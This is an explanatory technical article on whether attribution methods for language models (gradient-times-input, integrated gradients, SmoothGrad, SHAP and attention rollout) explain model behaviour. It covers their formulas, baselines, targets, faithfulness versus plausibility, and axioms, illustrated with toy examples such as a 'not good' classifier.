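# Whether gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and attention rollout explain what language models do

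## What an attribution score claims

Attribution methods give every word of a language model's input a number meant to measure how much that word contributed to the model's output. Engineers use them to trace a false sentence in a machine-written summary back to its source, or to find the part of a prompt that set off a harmful reply. Among the common methods, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad use derivatives of the output, SHAP uses the effect of adding words to subsets of the input, and attention rollout uses weights that the model computes while producing its answer. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting numbers explain what the model did, partly because they use "explain" for quite different claims.

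### From text to logits

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It works on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transformer, the architecture most language models use, processes these tokens. The model first uses a table to convert each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

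Attention works through attention weights. For a given position, each of the layer's attention heads computes non-negative numbers, summing to one, over that position and the ones before it. It transforms the vectors at those positions with a learned matrix and adds them up in proportion to the weights. The layer then adds the result to the vector already there instead of overwriting it, and does the same with the output of the feed-forward network. These additions are residual connections:

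x′ = x + attention(x), then x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

One consequence is that the last token's own embedding can reach the end of the network without going through any attention head.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a logit, a score that can be any real number, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits have no absolute scale, because adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

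Because these steps are differentiable, we can compute a gradient, which lists the rate at which a chosen output changes with each number in the input embeddings. The gradient measures sensitivity only near the actual input, so it may not predict the effect of removing a whole word, which is a much larger change.

### Scores, baselines and heat maps

An attribution score is a number that a method assigns to one input token as its contribution to one output of the model, called the target, such as the logit of the next token. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution for a function F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline input x′ as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to x′. In a language model, each xᵢ is a single coordinate of an embedding, so a method has to combine the values for a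 token's coordinates to get one score per token.

The baseline is the input that stands for "nothing there". Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by noting that people who blame a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They use a black image for an image classifier and suggest an all-zero embedding for text, which is a less obvious choice because it need not correspond to any token. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

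Readers mostly meet the scores as a heat map, with the text coloured according to the numbers. The same course page has a small example. The input is "The cat sat on the mat", the predicted next token is "because", and the scores, which are the sizes of the gradients, run as follows:

| The | cat | sat | on | the | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The page concludes that "cat" and "mat" were the most influential words, but the second "the" has the highest score, 0.40, and "mat" has only 0.12. The mistake is minor in a teaching example, but it shows how easily someone can report the words they would expect to matter, such as "cat" and "mat", instead of checking the scores.

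Even a reader who interprets the scores correctly may say that the model wrote "because" on account of the cat, which can mean at least three things.

### Three readings of a score

**The output would change without the word.** Leave-one-out measures this directly by computing the target with and without one token and taking the difference. Someone deciding which word to edit in a prompt needs this reading. The result can depend on whether one deletes the token, zeroes its embedding or replaces it with another token. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) add in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that removing words this way treats them as independent of one another, which words in a sentence seldom are.

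**The word received a share of the output.** On this reading, the scores divide a total among the words. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the mathematics of integrated gradients already existed in economics, as a rule for splitting the cost of a project among participants with different demands. The scores in the table above don't fit this reading. They add up to 1.12, which is more than any probability can be, and the sizes of gradients need not add up to a meaningful total.

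Attribution methods can give different scores for the same function without any error in calculation, even when they divide the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller variable between baseline and input and therefore determines the minimum. The Shapley method, on which SHAP is based, adds the variables one at a time in every possible order. Whichever variable comes second produces the whole rise, so each gets 1/2 on average. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Leave-one-out gives a third answer. Resetting either variable to 0 reduces the output to 0, so both score 1, and the scores sum to twice the change in output.

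**The model used the word in its computation.** An auditor who asks whether a hiring model drew on an applicant's sex wants to know whether this claim is true. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why removing a word can fail to show whether the model used it. The paper starts from the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence, in which an event E depends on C if E would occur given C and would not occur without C. Lewis noted that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, because an effect can have several causes that are each enough alone. Suppose a review calls a film "dull and tedious", and either adjective is enough to settle a classifier's verdict. Deleting just one of them leaves the verdict unchanged, so both words get a removal score of about zero, although the classifier may have used both. Similarly, a score of zero on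 the word "she" doesn't show that the hiring model ignored the applicant's sex, since a first name elsewhere in the application may carry the same information.

Mueller also describes a case in which each event in a causal chain depends on the one before it, but the last does not depend on the first. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, a word can set off one process in a network and a second process that cancels the effect of the first. The output then does not depend on the word, but an account of the computation that left out the word would still be wrong. Mueller thinks this kind of dependence will usually not carry through a causal chain in neural networks unless all the information passes through a single bottleneck.

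### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. This distinction helps separate what an attribution score means from the impression a heat map makes. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

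A convincing heat map is no evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They can only judge whether the coloured words are the ones they would have used themselves, and the model may have used others. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document. It answered 65.7% of the items correctly. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model gave the same answer as before on 64.0% of the items, in most cases with little loss of confidence. For many of those answers, a faithful heat map would put hardly any weight on the question and would look absurd. The model was built on BERT-base, which is small and old, so the 64% figure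 is weak evidence about current systems. But it is still a mistake to infer that a heat map is faithful because it looks right, for any model that might take such a shortcut.

Showing that people work better with the explanations doesn't establish that the explanations describe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the others, and their decisions improve, even though every map is a false account of what the model did.

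A faithful attribution can still mislead its reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) studies models in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor sees only those. The highlighted words are faithful by construction because the predictor receives nothing else. A reader may take them for a summary, or for the evidence behind the decision, but the selector may have made the decision itself and encoded it in its choice of words, for example by highlighting the beginning of the text for one class and the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, it recovered one such model's decisions 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They claim only that the predictor could have relied on these positions.

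"Reasoning process" remains vague, and attempts to define it more precisely have to choose among the three readings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls scores faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a stated family of interventions, such as replacing a token with a mask token, and if the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. This makes the removal reading testable but does not capture which words the model uses: if the family contains only replacements of single tokens, scores of zero for both "dull" and "tedious" count as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful without exception, and call for assessing degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and inputs.

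### Fixing the target

To interpret a score, readers also need to know which output it refers to. This matters little for a classifier with two classes, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and each choice determines several things at once.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the input "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". When the target is the single token "barking", gradient-times-input and similar methods usually give the highest score to the word just before it, "from". This is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig therefore use as the target the model's output for "barking" minus its output for an alternative. The word "dog" stands out when the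 alternative is "crying", and "stop" does when it is "walking", since people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking. If the outputs are logits, the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

To test the idea, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself", where "teenagers" determines which pronoun is correct. On GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive scores identified the deciding word better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this is a result about plausibility, because the researchers decided in advance which word ought to matter. It does show that a score for the next token, without an alternative to compare it with, can be a poor answer to the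 question people had in mind.

The target can also be a whole generated answer. Its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the answer so far. The answer's tokens are therefore both outputs and inputs. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows what goes wrong when analysts forget this. Asked to translate "The dog is black", a model writes "Le chien est noir". An attribution for "noir" over the entire context concentrates on "Le chien est", which does help to predict an adjective. If the analyst holds those words fixed and scores only the prompt, the weight moves to "black". Someone investigating an invented fact in a summary could easily score the entire context, see little weight on the source document, and wrongly conclude that the document did not influence the invented fact.

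Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on 120 factual questions. The model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total score, and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to the chat template's formatting tokens. When he held the generated tokens fixed, the new ranking of the prompt tokens correlated with the original at only 0.63. These figures come mostly from one model and from answers of at most 16 tokens, so the percentages will not carry over to long answers. Walker and Ewetz (2025) make a related point about long answers in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*: a word in the prompt can influence a late sentence through earlier ones, and a method that ignores this indirect influence gives an incomplete account.

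Even for a single output token, the attribution ranking depends on whether the target is the token's logit, probability or log-probability. In Nguyen's experiment, the rankings for these three targets correlated at between 0.47 and 0.62. This is partly because a token's probability depends on its competitors' logits as well as its own. At any one input, the gradients of probability and log-probability differ only by a positive factor that is the same for all input tokens, so gradient-times-input ranks those tokens identically for both targets. Integrated gradients averages gradients over many inputs between the baseline and the actual text, and the factor changes from one input to the next, so the two rankings can differ.

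Researchers have tested what the scores can support in several ways. Proofs establish which properties a formula has for every model, and what those properties do and do not imply. In some experiments, researchers replace a model's attention weights with others to see whether the prediction changes, and in others they examine attention rollout in transformers. They also randomise a model's weights, or plant a cue in the training data so that they know what the model relies on. In deletion tests, they remove the highest-scoring words from the input. Some researchers change the model's internal activations and compare the effects with the scores, and others study people who work with the scores.

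## How the five methods compute their scores

A review of two words is enough to make the methods disagree. Suppose a classifier reads "not good" and returns a number that is positive for praise and negative for criticism. Let n be 1 when "not" is present and 0 when it is absent, let g do the same for "good", and let the classifier compute

f(n, g) = g − 2ng

"Good" alone then gets 1, "not" alone gets 0, an empty text gets 0 and "not good" gets −1. Dropping "not" raises the output from −1 to 1, so the leave-one-out score of "not" is −2. Dropping "good" raises the output from −1 to 0, so "good" scores −1. In a real model each word is a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates instead of a single number, but the calculations below work the same way.

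### Gradient-times-input

Early heat maps for image classifiers coloured each pixel by its gradient alone. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, report that multiplying the gradient by the input improves the maps substantially. They also give a reason for the multiplication. The product is a first-order Taylor approximation, an estimate from the local slope, of the change in output from setting the input to zero. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trace the version for text to a 2015 paper by Denil and colleagues. For a token i with embedding coordinates xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂ and so on, it is

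score(i) = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ × ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ

Gradient-times-input runs the model on the text and computes the gradient of a chosen target F with respect to each token's embedding. It then multiplies the gradient by the embedding, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products to get the token's score. One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores of all tokens.

In the example, the derivative with respect to n is −2g = −2, and the derivative with respect to g is 1 − 2n = −1. Both inputs are 1, so the scores are (−2, −1), the same as leave-one-out. They agree because f is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so the slope gives the exact effect of removal.

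Many neural networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative and therefore have a gradient of zero there. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network in which two inputs, both at −1, give a ReLU a negative input. The network's output is 0.1, compared with 0.5 when both inputs are zero. The gradient for each input is zero, so gradient-times-input gives both a score of zero, although together they lowered the output by 0.4.

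A token's score also depends on how the values for its embedding coordinates are combined. Instead of taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, some researchers use the gradient alone and compute its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or its mean. For a token with embedding (1, 1) and gradient (3, −3), the dot product and the mean are both 0, but the L1 norm is 6. A norm is also never negative, so it can't separate a word that raised the output from one that lowered it. Bastings and colleagues show that in one film review, the L2 norm of the gradient gives the token "eastwood" the highest score of all tokens, while gradient-times-input gives it the lowest, for the same model and prediction. A developer who suspects that the model has linked actors' names to a verdict could find evidence for or against this, depending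 on the method.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient of zero at the input says nothing about the slope elsewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore take the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, average it, and multiply by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

At α = 0 the model receives the baseline, at α = 1 it receives the actual text, and in between it receives a blend of the two. In practice one replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

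IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

A token's score is the sum over its coordinates. Each point requires one gradient computation, though a program can process several points in one batch. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model.

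For "not good", with 0 as the baseline for both words, n and g both equal α as α rises from 0 to 1. The derivative for "not" is −2α, which averages −1. The derivative for "good" is 1 − 2α, which averages 0. It starts at 1 because adding a little "good" to an almost empty text raises the output, and it ends at −1 because "not" is fully present by then. The scores are therefore −1 for "not" and 0 for "good".

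The exact scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), here −1, so comparing the computed total with this value shows whether m is large enough. With four points, the example gives −1.25 and −0.25, a total of −1.5. With 100 points, it gives −1.01 and −0.01, a total of −1.02. Passing this check shows only that the arithmetic is accurate. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) applied IG to BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, after training it further to classify film reviews. Going from 50 to 250 points reduced the error in the total from 0.304 to 0.055. When he masked the highest-scoring fifth of the words, the predicted probability fell by 0.345 with the 50-point scores and by 0.352 with the 250-point scores, so the extra computation hardly changed which words scored highest.

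### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted cleaner heat maps for images. Maps of the raw gradient look speckled, and they suspected that the gradient fluctuates over tiny distances. To check, they moved one image by an amount too small to see and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel on the way. The derivatives swung sharply although the network classified every version correctly. Their remedy is to average the gradient over K copies of the input, each with different random noise:

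SmoothGrad(x) = (1/K) Σₖ ∇F(x + εₖ)

where each εₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The cost is K gradients.

Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level σ and the number of noisy copies by eye. A σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values removed speckle while keeping the image's structure, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. They also compared SmoothGrad with other methods by looking at maps for 200 images, and preferred maps that highlighted only the object, which is a judgement of plausibility. They mention that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. The speckled maps would then be faithful, and smoothing would remove correct information.

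These settings don't automatically carry over to text. A picture of a gazelle with 10% noise still shows a gazelle, but an embedding with added noise no longer corresponds to any word. Embedding coordinates also have no fixed range, as pixel values do, so users have to choose σ again for each model.

SmoothGrad also returns a gradient, which must be multiplied by the input to be comparable with the other scores. Smilkov and colleagues show maps with and without this multiplication, and note that it gives every pixel with the value 0 a score of 0, so a black ball on a white background could never be highlighted. In the "not good" example, the gradient is linear in n and g, so the noise cancels in the average and SmoothGrad times the input again gives (−2, −1). SmoothGrad times the input can differ from gradient-times-input only where the gradient is curved or jumps.

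### SHAP

SHAP treats the tokens as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the target. It uses no gradients and divides the payoff among them using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The players join one at a time, each gets credit for the change in payoff when it joins, and its final score is its average credit over all possible orders (Lundberg and Lee, 2016, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*). If "not" joins first, it gets 0 and "good" gets −1. If "good" joins first, it gets 1 and "not" gets −2. The final scores are therefore −1 for "not" and 0 for "good".

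Many orders put the same tokens ahead of token i, so one can group them by subset. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the name SHAP, give the grouped formula. For M tokens it is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. v(S) is the target's value when only the tokens in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the tokens in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

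Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because each subset of tokens needs its own run of the model, and the number of subsets doubles with every token. Twenty tokens have about a million subsets, and 100 tokens have about 10³⁰. One can instead sample orders of the players at random, which takes one run per player for each order. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) does this with whole pieces of a retrieved context as the players. With about 10 pieces and 50 sampled orders, it needs about 500 runs, which saves only about half of the 1,024 needed for the exact values. The saving is much larger with more players.

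Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, turns the problem into a regression. It fits a linear function φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ to the model's outputs on subsets, where zᵢ is 1 if token i is present. A subset of size s gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, so the fit has to match the model there. With 10 tokens, a subset of one token or nine tokens weighs 70 times as much as a subset of five.

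For "not good", the two coefficients must add up to −1 to match the output for the full text. Under that constraint, the least-squares fit to the outputs for "not" alone (0) and "good" alone (1) is (−1, 0). It predicts −1 and 0 for those two inputs, so it is off by 1 both times. Over all four versions of the text, its squared error is the same as that of always guessing the average output. SHAP values divide one total among the words, and they can predict the model's output poorly when some words are missing. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that SHAP did worse than such a constant guess on long inputs, although some of that error may come from estimating the values with too few runs.

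Because even the regression needs all 2ᴹ subsets to be exact, Kernel SHAP in practice fits a sample of them. Recent estimators try to get more out of each run:

- Leverage SHAP keeps the linear function but samples the subsets differently. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains that its sampling gives every subset size the same chance, and that a mathematical guarantee backs this choice.
- PolySHAP adds products of variables to the regression. With a term for ng it could fit the example exactly, and then give half of the −2 to each word.
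- OddSHAP, from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), exploits the fact that Shapley values depend only on differences between a subset and its complement. In the example, "not" alone minus "good" alone is −1, and the full text minus the empty text is also −1. Their average is the score of "not". An estimator can therefore run the model on complementary pairs and ignore everything else about the function.
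- ShapleyOG uses the results so far to choose which pair of subsets to try next. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, report lower average errors than non-adaptive estimators in the same total time, once a model run takes a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs are enough. At that speed, 3,000 runs take five minutes.

For longer inputs, Butler and colleagues train a substitute for the model that takes less compute to run. They mask random sets of words, record the model's output each time, fit an ensemble of decision trees to the results, and calculate Shapley values from the trees with a formula. For generated text, they record the perplexity of the original answer, which is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. An older method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 model runs for 100 tokens, and theirs was as accurate with about a tenth as many. It works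 because important combinations of words in these models tend to contain smaller important combinations, a pattern that trees learn easily. They still used roughly 4,000 to 37,000 runs per explanation on texts of 256 to 512 words. For one of their question-answering datasets, they scored whole sentences instead of words, which takes less compute but doesn't show which word in a sentence mattered.

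*TokenShapley* (2025) builds a nearest-neighbour model from the context and computes that model's exact Shapley values in polynomial time. Anyone applying these values to the language model has to show that the two models behave alike.

### Attention rollout

A transformer's attention weights are a by-product of every run, which makes them tempting as scores. In the upper layers, however, they refer to positions whose vectors already contain information from other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input tokens. They first average a layer's attention heads into one matrix W, whose entry in row a, column b is the weight that position a gives to position b. Leaving out the feed-forward network and the learned matrix that transforms the vectors, a layer turns the list of vectors V into V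 + WV, which equals (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of W + I sums to 2, so they halve it:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The rollout is the product of these matrices over all L layers, A_L × … × A₁. Each entry sums the weights of all paths from an input token to an output position, where a path's weight is the product of the matrix entries along it. The scores are the entries in the row for the position where the model produces its answer.

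The function f has no attention weights, so suppose instead that a classifier has two layers, each position can attend to both words, and the classifier computes its answer from the position of "good". In layer 1, "not" gives 0.8 of its attention to itself and 0.2 to "good", while "good" gives 0.6 to "not" and 0.4 to itself. In layer 2, "good" divides its attention equally between the two words. Averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix gives the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) for layer 1, and (0.25, 0.75) for "good" in layer 2. The score of "not" is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45, and the score of "good" is 0.55.

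Rollout's scores don't depend on which output is being explained. It uses only the attention weights, which depend on the text and are computed before the model turns the final vector into logits. If the classifier has one logit for "positive" and one for "negative", both logits and their difference get the same scores, (0.45, 0.55). Rollout would also give the same scores for "barking", "crying" and "walking" after "Can you stop the dog from", although Yin and Neubig found that different words determine which of them the model prefers. The scores change only when the answer comes from another position, such as when the model goes on to the next token. They are also never negative, so rollout cannot show that "not" lowered the output.

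Attention rollout takes one run of the model plus some matrix multiplication, which is less computation than any of the other methods need. The factor 0.5 assumes that the attention result and the vector already in place are equally large in every layer, but they may not be. Abnar and Zuidema call for caution because of such simplifications, and say that in models that read from left to right, one should first correct for a bias towards early tokens.

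### Which question each answer fits

The table puts the results for "not good" beside those for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0).

| Method | "not good" | min(x₁, x₂) | Cost for M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (−2, −1) | (1, 1) | M + 1 runs |
| Gradient-times-input | (−2, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 gradient |
| SmoothGrad × input | (−2, −1) | (1, 0) if the noise is small | about 50 gradients |
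| Integrated gradients | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 20 to 300 gradients, sometimes 1,000 |
| SHAP | (−1, 0) | (½, ½) | 2ᴹ runs, or a sample |
| Attention rollout | needs attention weights | needs attention weights | 1 run |

An editor who wants to improve the review by cutting one word should use (−2, −1), because cutting "not" raises the output by 2 and cutting "good" raises it by 1. These scores add up to −3, but the editor has no reason to add them when cutting only one word. Someone who wants to divide the total of −1 between the words should use (−1, 0). An editor could misread the 0 as meaning that cutting "good" would not change the output.

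The classifier plainly used "good", but an auditor could not tell that from either pair. IG and SHAP give the word a score of 0 because its positive effect without "not" and its negative effect with "not" cancel out.

IG and SHAP agree here because both split the effect of a product such as −2ng equally between its factors. They differ on the minimum because IG raises both variables together, while SHAP raises one after the other. IG's (1, 0) suits someone who wants to know which variable limits the output, because raising x₂ above 3 would not increase it. Someone who wants both variables to share the credit because both are necessary will prefer SHAP's (½, ½). Gradient-times-input agrees with IG on the minimum only because the slope does not change along the line.

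### Choosing a baseline for text

All these scores except rollout's depend on what "absent" means. In the example, an absent word was a blank with the value 0. Suppose instead that the baseline is the review "bad", with n = 0 and g = −1. The classifier gives it −1, the same as "not good", so there is no difference to divide, and both IG and SHAP give (0, 0). In leave-one-out, replacing "good" with "bad" in the original review changes the output from −1 to 1, so "good" scores −2 instead of −1. Neither set of scores is wrong, because each measures "not good" against a different baseline.

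Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero embedding as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes the zero vector the extreme case of an unimportant word. Gradient-times-input uses this baseline implicitly, since it estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero.

Programs use the **padding token** to fill out short texts to a common length. Enguehard objects that training gives the token's embedding no meaning, so it may lie close to some words and far from others by accident. Words near it would then get small scores for no good reason.

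**Mask token.** BERT and similar models learned to predict masked words, so the mask token represents an unknown word in those models. When Enguehard used it instead of padding as the baseline, IG did much better in tests that mask the highest-scoring words. However, GPT-2 has no mask token, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the same point about autoregressive models in general, which predict each token from those before it. These models also never learned to treat zero or padding embeddings as missing information. The paper uses IG with a mask baseline on a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position.

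Deleting a token requires no special embedding and works with any model, including one that users can reach only through a text interface. But it shifts every later word to an earlier position, and it can leave either a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when "not" is removed from "the film was not good", or an ungrammatical one, as when "was" is removed. Integrated gradients cannot use deletion because it follows a straight line between two inputs, which must have the same length.

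Lundberg and Lee define SHAP's v(S) as the model's expected output given the tokens in S, which means averaging over words that could plausibly fill the gaps. This keeps the texts realistic, but each subset needs several runs and a second model to propose the words. As a shortcut, they allow drawing the missing features independently of those present, or replacing them with their averages. In text, independent draws can produce sentences that nobody would write. Sampling also changes the comparison, since the score for "good" now measures its effect relative to words like "bad", "great" and "funny" instead of relative to a missing word.

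### Embeddings that belong to no word

Even with a realistic baseline, IG computes gradients at unrealistic inputs along the path to the real text. A vocabulary's embeddings are a finite set of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the line from a baseline to the embedding of "good" usually passes through no other token's embedding. Halfway from the zero vector, for example, the model receives the embedding of "good" at half its length, an input it never saw in training. IG gives the gradients at such points the same weight as the gradients at the real text.

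Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest word. On film reviews it was 0.302 for BERT and 0.669 for RoBERTa, a related model. Their repair, Discretized IG, bends the path towards real words. Starting from the actual word, it repeats two steps:

1. Pick an anchor from the word's nearest neighbours. One variant takes the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in step 2, another the neighbour with the most coordinates already in the right range.
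2. Adjust the anchor's remaining coordinates so that each one lies between the current word and the baseline, and use the result as the next point. This keeps every coordinate moving in one direction, which Sanyal and Ren require for the sum that replaces the integral.

The points still aren't words because of the adjustment, but the better variant reduced the distance to 0.173 for BERT and 0.439 for RoBERTa. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for a suitable word near each.

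Sanyal and Ren found that Discretized IG beat ordinary IG on eight of nine combinations of model and dataset when they used a padding baseline. Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline and measured how far the prediction fell after masking the top words. By that measure, ordinary IG did better on all nine. In these older models, the choice of baseline mattered more than how close the path stayed to real words.

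Enguehard was concerned that IG changes all words at once, so that halfway along the path every word in the model's input is a blend of its baseline and real embeddings. His Sequential IG moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the other words unchanged. This requires one IG calculation per word. Running it with BERT on 2,000 longer film reviews took about five days on a single graphics card. Sequential IG outperformed ordinary IG in most of his comparisons.

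A simpler explanation for the improvement than better paths is that Sequential IG measures the effect of masking each word, which gives it an advantage because the tests that favoured it also mask words. When only one word moves, the scores of its coordinates add up to the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked, as Enguehard notes. This is the leave-one-out score, apart from a scaling factor common to all words, and the intermediate embeddings don't affect it. For "not good", Sequential IG therefore gives (−2, −1) before scaling, where IG gave (−1, 0). Running the model 26 times, without computing gradients, would give the same ranking for a sentence of 25 words. Intermediate embeddings matter only when several words move together, because the gradients there determine how IG divides the total among the words.

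## Which axioms each method satisfies

Nobody knows in advance how much each word contributed to an output, so researchers have no correct answers to compare the scores with. Sundararajan and colleagues considered tests such as altering the top-scoring pixels of an image. They found that an odd result could come from the altered image, the model or the attribution method, and that no test they could think of would separate the three. They turned to axioms, properties that any sensible scores should have. Researchers can prove or disprove that a formula satisfies an axiom without running a model.

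### Six axioms

- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the target at the input minus the target at the baseline. Anyone who reads the scores as amounts needs this, for example to break an insurance premium down into the facts about a customer that raised or lowered it.
- Sensitivity: if input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero. Nothing else could have changed the output.
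- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores. Training can arrive at different weights for one and the same function, depending on the random starting point, and Sundararajan and colleagues do not want the scores to vary with such accidents. An auditor who asks how a model computed its answer may want them to vary, since two networks can reach the same outputs in different ways.
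- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets a score of zero.
- Linearity: if a target is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. One can then get the scores for "barking" rather than "crying" by subtracting one logit's scores from the other's.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

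Completeness does not imply sensitivity for every method, although Sundararajan and colleagues say it does. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points this out. A rule that always credits the first word with the whole change in the output satisfies completeness, but it fails sensitivity when only the second word differs from the baseline. The implication holds for integrated gradients (IG) because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives every unchanged feature a score of zero, so if only one feature differs from the baseline, it receives credit for the whole change.

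### A function that levels off

Sundararajan and colleagues show that gradients fail sensitivity with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The slope at 2 is zero, so gradient-times-input gives a score of 0. Along IG's path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

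SmoothGrad helps only a little. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a noisy copy of the input falls below 1, where the slope is 1, with probability 0.023, because the noise must be more than two standard deviations below its mean. The smoothed gradient is therefore about 0.02, and multiplying it by the input gives about 0.05. With 50 copies, roughly a third of runs have no copy below 1 and return exactly 0.

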